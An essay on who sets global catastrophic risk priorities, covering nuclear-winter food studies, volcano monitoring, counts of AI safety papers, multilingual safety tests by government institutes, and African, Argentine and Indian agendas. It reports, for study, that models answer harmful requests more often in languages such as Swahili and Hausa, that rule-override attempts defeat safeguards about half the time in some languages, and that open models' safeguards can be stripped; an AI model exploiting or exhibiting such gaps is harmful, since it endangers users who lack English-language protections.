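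In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), the historian Andrew Ross argues that the disagreement divides scientists by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross clearly sympathizes with the first group and thinks the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that nuclear winter would undermine. Both groups work in the United States, so their country can't explain why their findings differ.

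Researchers have also tested the later steps with other models. Results from six crop models in Jägermeyr and colleagues' *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (2020) had already suggested that Xia's crop model, if anything, underestimates crop losses from a small war. ScienceBlog's *What Happens to Our Food If the Bombs Drop?* reports that Penn State researchers have since simulated maize with another model and found that production could fall by up to 80 per cent. A larger comparison at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, will include shortages of fertilizer, seed and labour, which Xia's team left out. None of this work settles how much soot would rise.

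Some effects of the same war would fall mainly on northern countries. Soot damages the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the smallest India–Pakistan war would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. In the first 10 to 15 years, Russia, the United States and China would have the largest increases, and African countries would have small ones. The total over the century is tiny compared with 255 million deaths from hunger.

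### Volcanoes without instruments

Past volcanic eruptions provide some evidence of who would go hungry after a large one. After the Laki eruption in Iceland in 1783, the African monsoon weakened, the Nile ran low and famine followed in Egypt. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, crops failed as far away as New England. An eruption can therefore harm people on the other side of the world.

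Many dangerous volcanoes have no instruments near them. Envirotec (2022) reports that only 27 per cent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby. Researchers also know the locations of only a handful of the 97 largest eruptions of the past 60,000 years, so some dangerous volcanoes may still be unidentified.

The gaps matter because a quiet volcano can still be dangerous. Live Science's *The world's 'hidden' volcanoes pose the greatest risk for global crisis* reports that in regions such as the Pacific, South America and Indonesia, a volcano with no recorded eruptions erupts every seven to ten years. Nobody was monitoring El Chichón in Mexico before it erupted in 1982 and killed about 2,000 people. In November 2025, Hayli Gubbi in Ethiopia erupted for the first time in recorded history, and its ash reached Yemen and the skies over northern India.

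A seismometer mainly helps people living near a volcano, who might have time to leave before an eruption. It cannot stop the eruption from cooling the planet, so a donor interested only in global harvests has less reason to pay for one in Ethiopia. Still, a few months' warning could also help distant governments build up food stocks.

### The UN's panel on nuclear war

A United Nations vote gives a rough idea of which governments want the effects of nuclear war studied. In November 2024, 144 countries voted in a General Assembly committee to set up an independent scientific panel. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, and 30 countries abstained, including the United States. The United Kingdom argued that the devastating consequences were already well known. According to Ross, China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, so neither India nor Pakistan supported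 the study, although they might fight a nuclear war.

The resolution's two sponsors were Ireland and New Zealand, as Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's head of disarmament, noted in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*. Both are rich and have no nuclear weapons. But the resolution could not have won 144 votes from the UN's 193 members without wide support in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Possession of nuclear weapons seems to explain the opposition better than wealth does. However, voting for a study requires little of a government and doesn't show that it would put nuclear war ahead of debt or drought.

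The General Assembly approved the panel in December 2024, and the Secretary-General appointed its 21 members in July 2025. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists agriculture, public health and the social sciences among the panel's subjects and says the panel must also hear from affected communities. The panel held a consultation in New York in April 2026 and had a session scheduled in Geneva for that September. In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), by Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the assessment as still under way. The panel's report is due in 2027.

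Masao Tomonaga, a physician and Nagasaki survivor who is one of the panel's deputy chairs, has said he hopes to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). His claim goes further than Xia's estimates, in which more than a billion people survive even the largest war. Governments that opposed the panel could use the remark to argue that the panel had reached its conclusion in advance.

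### Which remedies researchers study

If the soot estimates are roughly right, a few researchers at wealthy institutions have studied a danger whose victims would mostly live elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, one of the risk field's main donors, helped pay for Xia's study. A narrow group of researchers and funders can therefore choose to study threats to a much wider population.

Their location may have more influence on the remedies. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States, a country chosen partly for its large food reserves and varied industry, could make food without crops, fish or foreign trade. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates what New Zealand could grow if all its trade stopped. Both questions are worth asking, but the answers would be of limited use to a country that depends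 on imported wheat, such as Egypt.

An agreement to keep grain moving between countries might save more lives in Egypt than a new crop would. Yet Existential Crunch describes research on how to maintain trade and cooperation after a nuclear war as almost non-existent. The focus on rich countries has some exceptions. ALLFED's researchers have studied malnutrition in low-income regions and found that people there might not get enough of the emergency foods without trade and a lot of aid. Researchers in Latin America have begun to plan for food shortages in their own region.

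## Which AI failures are studied and tested

Of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, only 28 were mainly about the dangers people usually mean by catastrophic AI risk, such as systems that deceive their developers or help someone make a biological weapon. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports this count as part of a study of whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and finds that it almost never does. Few safety papers at these conferences are about either catastrophe or harms that already exist, though critics often say that fear of the first has crowded out work on the second.

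### What the conference papers are about

Silva, in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and Oduro, in New York, chose seven technical conferences and three on ethics and society. A language model then sorted every paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of ordinary systems, and everything else. A second, closer reading removed papers in which safety or ethics was a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

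The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), overtaking the number of ethics papers that year. Safety and ethics papers differ in what they mention and in the evidence they use.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
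| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | None | 1.8% (77 papers) |

Three technical topics account for 72 per cent of the safety papers: working out what happens inside a model, which is the largest, finding ways to make models misbehave so that developers can fix the faults, and training models to follow people's intentions. The 28 papers on catastrophic risk consist of 14 on deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling systems that may be untrustworthy, and one on biological risk. Eleven papers in six years is very few for dangerous capabilities, which specialists in the 2026 Delphi study gave the highest average severity of any AI risk.

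The count of 28 is probably too low. The study counts each paper under one main topic, so a paper on training models to refuse dangerous requests would count as training even if it was motivated by concern about biological weapons. The total would rise to 178, or 8 per cent of safety papers, if it included the 113 papers on supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors and the 37 on the theory of how goal-directed systems behave. The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and industry reports, where AI companies publish many of their own tests. Even so, catastrophe clearly does not dominate what these conferences publish.

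### How the definitions widen the gap

The study's design produced some of the difference between 11 and 78 per cent, so not all of it reflects what researchers care about. Each paper had to go into exactly one class, and Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That definition would naturally fill the class with papers that mention harm to people.

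The definition of harm has a similar effect. An abstract counted if even one sentence mentioned harm to people, but not if it mentioned only catastrophic risk. A paper warning that an AI system could kill everyone on Earth might therefore be among the 89 per cent of safety papers classed as mentioning no harm to people.

The same problem affects the figures on race. The study classified papers about social bias in language models as ethics unless they addressed it mainly as a problem of advanced AI. Several papers in the collection show that filters for toxic text, or the training meant to make models safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. The study counted these papers as ethics, although they describe failures of safety measures.

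Of the ethics papers that mention harm to people, 77, or about 2.3 per cent, name Black communities. At the same rate, about six of the 246 safety papers that mention such harm would name them, whereas the study found none. The shortfall is real, but reclassifying six of the 77 papers as safety research would remove it. Safety research omits Black communities mostly because few of its papers mention harm to people at all.

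Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions partly determine how research on race is classified, so they also looked at the words researchers used. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the language of safety. This result depends less on the definitions, because the language model recorded vocabulary separately from class. Silva and Oduro also found that 55 per cent of the 254 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. So researchers who study racial harm and those who study AI safety mostly publish in different places and describe problems in different terms.

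The definition also affects the size of the safety class. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers using a broader definition that included robustness and explanation. Silva and Oduro's study gave the safety label to only 27 per cent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. A second language model agreed closely with the first on which papers named Black communities, but less well on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. One of the study's two researchers then checked 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the first model on 73 per cent of them, but nobody checked for mistakes that both models made.

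Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or as bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. This is an interpretation, since they didn't measure severity. It draws on Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western man is taken to represent all of humanity.

The study is also only indirect evidence about geography, because it measures whether abstracts mention race, not where the researchers work or which countries they write about. An abstract about Black patients in Chicago would count as naming Black communities, but one about welfare claimants in Bihar would not. The closest the study comes to measuring geography is a category for ethics papers mainly about the Global South or decolonial ideas, which contains 42 papers, or 1 per cent of the ethics class. The list of safety topics has no equivalent category, so the study cannot show how many safety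 papers deal with poorer countries.

### Safety in languages other than English

Researchers can see more directly who gets left out by asking a model the same question in different languages, such as English and Swahili, and comparing the answers, but few have done so. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety and found that the research gap between English and all other languages widened from 2020 to 2024. In about half of the English-only papers, the researchers did not mention which language they had tested. An earlier review, cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

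However, English is not a proxy for wealth. Yong and colleagues point out that even widely used languages with plenty of data get little attention, so the neglect extends to speakers of languages such as German and Japanese. Within Nigeria, the English tests benefit a lawyer in Lagos who uses a chatbot in English, but not a farmer in the north who speaks only Hausa.

The neglect has measurable effects. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open model on the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 (9.3 per cent) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, ranging from 6.7 per cent in Tagalog to 10.7 per cent in Swahili and Bengali. With only 75 requests, the true rate in English could be as high as about 4 per cent, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Software also translated the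 requests and judged the answers, and it may make more mistakes outside English. The gap was narrower than other researchers had measured on a different model in 2023, which is consistent with developers having done more safety training in other languages since then.

A safety test translated from English covers only the dangers its English-speaking authors thought of. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that translated tests tend to miss harms rooted in local culture. In one case it cites, a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A tester in California would be unlikely to ask about those products. The review also found that African languages have fewer safety tests than languages from other regions.

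One study in the review, however, found that for most languages with little data, translating a text into English and checking it there detected toxic language better than multilingual software did. This works when the harm is still recognizable in English, as an insult usually is. It is less likely to work when recognizing the harm requires local knowledge.

Many of the researchers behind the review work at institutions in Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa, and they made African languages a focus, whereas earlier reviews had placed them in a general category. This is evidence that location influences which AI failures people study, but only modest evidence, because Yong and colleagues, at Brown University and the AI company Cohere, had already documented the wider language gap.

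African testers have also begun to write their own tests. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, which the mobile operators' association GSMA supported, contains 4,216 tests in African languages or mixtures of languages. It came from a competition in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave.

### What governments found when they tested together

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and ten of them belong to an international network that has published three joint exercises. Languages became more central to the exercises after the first one.

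| Exercise | Led by | What the institutes tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | 14 in one of the tests |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Five kinds of harm | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | 9 |

The first was a rehearsal in which, according to NIST, the American standards agency, the three institutes wanted to learn how to work together and knew that some of the tests were probably too easy to produce new results. The February 2025 entry covers only the multilingual part of that exercise, which is the most informative of the three about language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from Asia, Europe, Canada, Australia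 and Kenya translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Singapore's institute ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and native speakers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to make a model ignore its rules. In that category, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

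The results don't follow a simple split between rich and poor countries. Mandarin and Japanese, like Kiswahili, lagged behind English, and both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories. For a Kenyan user, the choice of model could matter more than the choice between Kiswahili and English.

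Vij and colleagues also tested whether another AI model could replace the human judges. The model disagreed with them most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of answers) and Telugu (15 per cent), and more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, not including Kiswahili. A common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Vij and colleagues ran most of the tests only once, with few judges per language, and some translated prompts made little sense in their new setting. A Telugu prompt asked about the family of someone in Yokohama, for example. Another prompt was meant to test respect for copyright by asking about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian judges pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Copyright is simple compared with defamation, blasphemy or incitement, so tests of what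 counts as those will be much harder to translate.

When governments jointly tested models in many languages, they mostly checked whether the models would help with ordinary crime. None of the five categories they tested covered biological weapons or loss of control. This is further evidence that catastrophic risk takes up less of the practical work than critics of the focus on it assume, although some of the same institutes test for weapons and loss of control separately.

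### Who designs and runs the tests

Kenya is the only African member of the network, and its role shows that a new participant can contribute but may control little. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of all three exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. In the second exercise, Kenya's institute judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the two leaders, only one other institute contributed new tests.

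Kenya's participation changed what the institutes tested. But the exercise was already limited to leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, so the example can't show what Kenya would have chosen freely. Singapore ran the main tests for *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) and guided how participants should judge and analyse the results. An institute that considered something else a greater danger had no obvious way to get it tested.

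The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The published record shows no case of Kenya or Canada running a model, so national income is not the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents whether either country wanted to do more. They also report that automated judging in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network to check the judging in Telugu and Hindi.

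The same researchers examined 12 projects that tested AI for African languages or settings. African researchers led the design of eight, but only two teams, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, also controlled the computers, money and data they needed. The South African team used university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers, and had no outside funding. For another project, led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans. That project needed only one consumer graphics card, so the cost of hardware could not have kept the analysis in Europe. Adan and colleagues point instead to expertise, institutional capacity and who had the authority to run the evaluation.

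### Failures that reach a database

Prioritizing by past failures would require a good record of them, but the public databases of AI incidents have much the same weakness as EM-DAT's record of African heatwaves. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on news stories, mostly in English, and a large share of its cases are American. The United States also uses a lot of AI and has many journalists who write about it, so nobody can tell from the entries alone how much of the imbalance reflects real differences in harm.

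Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1,000 people in each of two countries. If reporters write about one case in 100 in the first country and one in 1,000 in the second, a database of every story will contain ten incidents from the first and one from the second. A company that used the database to decide where to improve its chatbot would probably start with the first country, although just as many people in the second received dangerous advice. The Hausa advice about toxic products is known because a researcher looked for such failures and published the results in English. If a family followed similar advice, their case would probably not appear in any international database.

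Even complete reporting would be little help with a kind of failure that may happen only once, such as loss of control.

### What the research agendas include

Two international documents take a wider view than the conference papers of which AI failures deserve attention. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks can include effects on society as a whole, such as changes in the labour market. Silva and Oduro chose a narrower definition because it matches the policies of the leading AI companies. Most of those policies have no trigger for discrimination, but NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination "at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

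The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a list of technical research priorities that more than 100 people from 13 countries drew up around a conference that May. It covers loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but also sexual abuse images, harm to users' mental health and the reliability of AI agents. It calls for safety tests in many languages. Its seven main areas do not include discrimination or unemployment, and it does not cover AI policy.

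The paper acknowledges that it was drafted in English by people who represent "some, but not all, parts of the world". It adds that an estimated 3.7 billion people do not use the internet, so much of humanity has no part in the conversation. However, many contributors worked in Singapore or at Chinese universities and companies, including Tsinghua, Alibaba and Huawei, and a few came from India and Kenya. The culture of Oxford or San Francisco does not easily explain why researchers in both China and the United States agreed that loss of control belongs on the list, though they may still share the outlook of people who build advanced AI. The contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities, so the list is better evidence of what they think is worth studying than of what they would fund first.

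### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a 2023 interview that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Critics fear that this way of thinking draws attention away from people AI already harms. The fear is reasonable, but the available evidence mostly goes against it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used online experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about bias, misinformation or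 lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments had a large sample of 10,800 people, according to a statement by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's title states the broader claim that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry about others too. But reading a few headlines differs from following years of news coverage, and the experiments included nobody in Kenya, India or Brazil. People who face more immediate dangers from AI, or have heard less about it, might react differently.

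An experiment on public opinion also cannot test Jehn's complaint that AI was taking money from other catastrophic risks. People can fear both extinction and unemployment, but a donor who spends a dollar on one cannot spend it on the other.

Conference papers are a closer measure of how researchers spend their time. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of all papers, even though the number of safety papers grew much faster. Ethics might have grown more without the increase in safety research, particularly at the technical conferences, which now have 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. But most of those safety papers are about how models work and behave, so if safety research did draw researchers away from ethics, fear of catastrophe was only part of the reason.

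### Dangers that would cross borders

The best defence of studying loss of control and AI-enabled weapons is that people everywhere have a stake in preventing them. A virus designed with the help of an AI system could spread from any airport and would probably kill a larger share of people where hospitals have few beds and vaccines arrive late.

Safety training can weaken outside English, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recognizes in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which deals with testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks in many languages. If a model's safeguards against weapons are weaker in Telugu, people who don't speak Telugu are also in danger. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) also treat this language gap as a global safety problem in *The Multilingual Divide and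 Its Impact on Global AI Safety*. Tests in more languages would therefore serve both people who worry mainly about catastrophe and those who worry mainly about unequal protection.

Countries that face the same danger don't all have the same power to prevent it. If a system escaped its developer's control in a data centre in Virginia, American officials could at least try to have it shut down. The Kenyan government could only ask them to, even if the system were already interfering with Kenya's banks and phone networks. Kenyans have as much reason as Americans to want researchers to solve this problem beforehand, and an additional reason to want their own institute to be able to run the tests.

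## Priorities set out by researchers and governments in the Global South

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for an African institute that could test advanced AI models itself. It is one of several agendas that researchers and governments in Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific have written in recent years. If the risk field has left out catastrophes that matter to people in these regions, these documents should name them. They disagree a good deal. The African paper is mostly about elections, foreign companies and jobs, while a smaller group based in Nairobi writes about AI that escapes human control. A Latin American group plans for nuclear winter, and Pacific governments have gone to court over sea-level rise.

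### What African researchers ask for

Twenty-five people wrote the African agenda, most of them at institutions in South Africa and Ghana. They sort AI risks into the same three groups as the International AI Safety Report, but choose their own emphasis within each.

Election interference is a prominent concern. Segun and colleagues report that altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. In Ghana, a self-described youth organization used ChatGPT to write comments about the presidential election until OpenAI banned its accounts. The Ghanaian case shows an attempt to sway voters but provides little evidence that it worked. Some of the paper's other examples predate today's AI, such as the rumours that led people to refuse treatment or attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They are still relevant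 because more convincing rumours would do more damage where few people trust officials.

The agenda also treats dependence on foreign companies as a safety risk, which the catastrophic risk field rarely does. Huawei plans to spend $430 million on African data centres, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya. A government that runs its services on foreign companies' systems may be unable to inspect them or keep its data private. The paper cites a 2020 report that Chinese hackers had copied camera footage from the African Union's headquarters, which China denied.

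Scarce computing power makes this dependence hard to escape. According to Segun and colleagues, Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 per cent of its data centres. So African researchers would struggle to run the large automated tests that AI safety institutes elsewhere use to find out what a model can do.

The fear about jobs concerns outsourced work in particular. Kenya and Ghana have spent years attracting call centres and other office work from abroad, and an industry association counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya. If an AI system can answer customers' questions more cheaply, companies in rich countries have less reason to send the work to Nairobi. Countries like these could then lose a route out of poverty that others have already used.

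The evidence on jobs is mixed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund analysis that found fewer jobs exposed to AI in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. In Latin America, exposure is highest among educated urban workers in formal jobs. Both findings are compatible with the African fear, because call centres employ few of Africa's workers but provide the kind of jobs that governments hoped to expand. The panel also warns that most research on AI and employment comes from rich countries and may not apply in the countries where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

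The African agenda mentions loss of control mainly in a heading. The text below it covers armed drones, private military contractors, and militants who might seize AI-enabled weapons from an army base in Nigeria or Mali. The agenda includes existential risk in its definition of AI safety and describes the risks of the most advanced models as universal. It doesn't argue that loss of control is unlikely or unimportant, but it focuses on other issues, partly out of concern that international discussions have become so technical that governments may overlook AI's social and economic effects.

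The paper's most quoted figure is that only 11 of the 41 African states examined (26.8 per cent) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. It comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which several of the paper's authors helped to compile. The index's researchers gathered their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so the figure is out of date and misses South Africa's draft AI policy of 2024 and anything later. The test was also lenient, so the figure may overstate how much was being done at the time. A state could pass on the work of a single university or campaign group. Kenya was the only state with evidence in all three categories (government policy, government action and work outside government), and part of its evidence was a passage in a digital plan calling for more research.

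Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Governments should base AI safety policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to economic harm.
2. An African AI Safety Institute should test models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced systems.
3. Schools, universities and the media should teach people how AI works and how to recognize its false output.
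4. Researchers should build an early warning system for disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety for at least ten years, and use it to negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The fourth step conflicts with another part of the paper. The system would scan social media, messaging services and radio for inflammatory stories and alert both the authorities and journalists. Yet the paper also warns that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition, and cites activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Uganda and Zimbabwe. A government could use the warning system to find its critics. The proposal doesn't say who would run it, and that would determine whether it protects an election or helps to rig it.

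The paper doesn't estimate the cost of the five steps or rank them, so it gives little idea of what its authors would give up for an institute. African governments have so far made weaker commitments. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists technical standards for safety and security eleventh among its 15 areas of action. The strategy supports an annual conference, but Segun and colleagues find little on safety in the declaration from a later African summit on AI. One critic, writing for the ILINA Program in Nairobi, asked in a title whether the strategy offered "Concrete Safety Proposals or High-tech Hype".

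### How countries without leading AI companies could prevent a disaster

Researchers connected to ILINA had already made a case much closer to the risk field's concerns. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) assume that AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at advanced tasks could cause a global catastrophe if they pursued their own goals. They criticize people working to prevent this for thinking almost entirely about the United States, China and Europe. As an example, they cite a 2023 hiring round in which Open Philanthropy preferred candidates who knew the politics of the United States, the European Union, Britain or China.

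They argue that other countries could affect the outcome in four ways. Each was plausible in 2023, but some have aged better than others.

A country can set rules for computers on its own territory. Abungu and colleagues cite estimates that only 325 to 1,400 data centres in the world were large enough to host an AI supercomputer. India had one public supercomputer ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft were planning very large data centres there. A government in that position could send inspectors and require companies to report large training runs, identify their customers, and pause if a model showed dangerous abilities. But most of the computers are elsewhere. The United Nations panel puts 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China, leaving 10 per cent for all other countries. Abungu and colleagues accept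 that American law would probably remain the main control on American companies.

Some countries also supply workers who help train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and developers use those choices to adjust the model. OpenAI's contractor Sama hired workers in Kenya for about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues think this gives the countries where the work takes place some influence over it. But a company could move the work if Kenya raised its standards, and Abungu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had used workers from many places, including the United States. Developers have since relied more on artificial data and automated feedback, so this influence has probably shrunk.

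Programmers in India or Brazil can also modify models that developers publish for anyone to download. This route looks more important now than in 2023. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards, and its original developer can do almost nothing about it, so the only government able to act may be that of the country where the programmer lives. Abungu and colleagues suggest requiring risk assessments for modified versions of the most advanced models, and government approval before release if the assessment finds a severe risk. They concede that few governments in the Global South have regulators strong enough for this, but argue that countries such as India manage complicated tasks, such as tax collection, when they care enough.

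The fourth proposed route is diplomacy, which has the most historical precedent. In 1994 a trade agreement obliged countries to protect drug patents for at least 20 years. As AIDS spread, South Africa and other countries argued that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's members confirmed in Doha that a government could let a manufacturer copy a patented drug without the owner's consent. Two years later they allowed countries with no drug factories to import the copies. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, India led developing countries in insisting that rich countries should make the largest emissions cuts. The final agreement says that developed countries "should" make absolute cuts and only encourages developing countries to move towards them.

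These precedents show that poorer countries can change global rules, but in both cases the changes gave those countries more freedom. Preventing an AI disaster would require them to support strict rules and enforce them at home, which is harder. South Africa, which Abungu and colleagues also mention, is a better precedent because it dismantled its own nuclear weapons and then became an influential advocate for disarmament.

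Several of their strongest examples also come from Singapore, which ranked third in a 2023 comparison of countries' AI capacity. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and helps lead governments' joint safety tests, so its influence is weak evidence of what Malawi could do. The argument works best for India, fairly well for Brazil, and for most other countries only if they negotiate as a group.

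In 2024 Abungu and four colleagues published *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* with a Canadian think tank. Segun and colleagues cite it in arguing that AI could do more harm in Africa than elsewhere, even if fewer people use it there, because governments have less money and weaker institutions. Abungu and Adan also co-wrote the African agenda, which has 25 authors. So the two papers don't represent rival camps, and people who fear losing control of AI can also co-write an agenda that hardly discusses that risk.

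### Food planning in Argentina

*Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis et al., 2024), a study from the think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, applies one of the risk field's standard disasters to Argentina. It calculates how much food the country could produce if smoke or ash blocked the sun. The worst case has 150 million tonnes of soot, the same amount as in the largest nuclear war that Xia's team simulated. Without preparation, production could fall to 30 per cent of today's level, leaving 1,500 kilocalories per person per day and causing a national famine. With suitable changes to what Argentina grows and how it uses the harvest, it would produce between 7,800 and 14,000 kilocalories per person, or three to six times what Argentines need.

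If each person needs about 2,400 kilocalories a day, that surplus would feed between a little over two and almost five people abroad for each of Argentina's roughly 46 million people. That is roughly 100 million to 220 million people, or between a sixth and a third of everyone else in Latin America and the Caribbean. These estimates assume that farmers make the changes in time and that fuel, fertilizer and ships are available.

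They also assume that Argentina would sell the food. *Food security in Argentina in the event of an abrupt reduction*, from IICA, an agricultural organization of the countries of the Americas, summarizes the group's recommendations, which include keeping trade open, rationing, planning for the water supply and feeding people the grain that now goes to animals. Keeping trade open would help importers such as Egypt, but it would be hard to do. Argentina suspended beef exports for a month in 2021 because prices at home were rising, and the pressure to suspend exports would be far greater in a famine.

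The project seems to have started with the risk field's list of threats. *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction*, the longer report on which the group bases its advice, was a joint project with ALLFED, and three of the 2024 article's five authors have worked for ALLFED. The article justifies studying Argentina by the country's possibly crucial role in such a disaster. That differs from choosing priorities by asking Argentines what they fear. La RED, also from Latin America, had started from the region's own losses, so groups from the same region can choose their priorities in different ways.

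Still, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales did work that Argentina's own institutions had not done. The foreword to its report acknowledges that the national risk plan doesn't cover a sudden loss of sunlight, and invites the group to join a council that advises the government on disasters. The group, now called Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, has since written a brief for the wider region, *Resiliencia agrícola en América Latina*. The invitation falls far short of preparations such as stockpiling, but planners have to consider a danger before a government can prepare for it.

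### India's summit on AI

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits and the first in the Global South. India named it the AI Impact Summit, whereas the British government had called the first, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. India organized its summit around "People, Planet and Progress". One of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The others covered skills, inclusion, science, efficient and resilient systems, wider access to computing power and data, and economic growth. The summit's declaration was not binding, like those of earlier summits.

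Governments in rich and poor countries alike seem to have moved from safety towards economic opportunity between 2023 and 2026. At Bletchley in 2023, India, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In 2025, a year before India's summit, France dropped "safety" from the title and held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris.

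India's AI guidelines from November 2025 list loss of control, the danger that most concerns catastrophic risk researchers, alongside malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. But they also adopt "innovation over restraint" as a principle. This gives more weight to the drawbacks of moving slowly, as one might expect from a country with many poor people and a large software industry.

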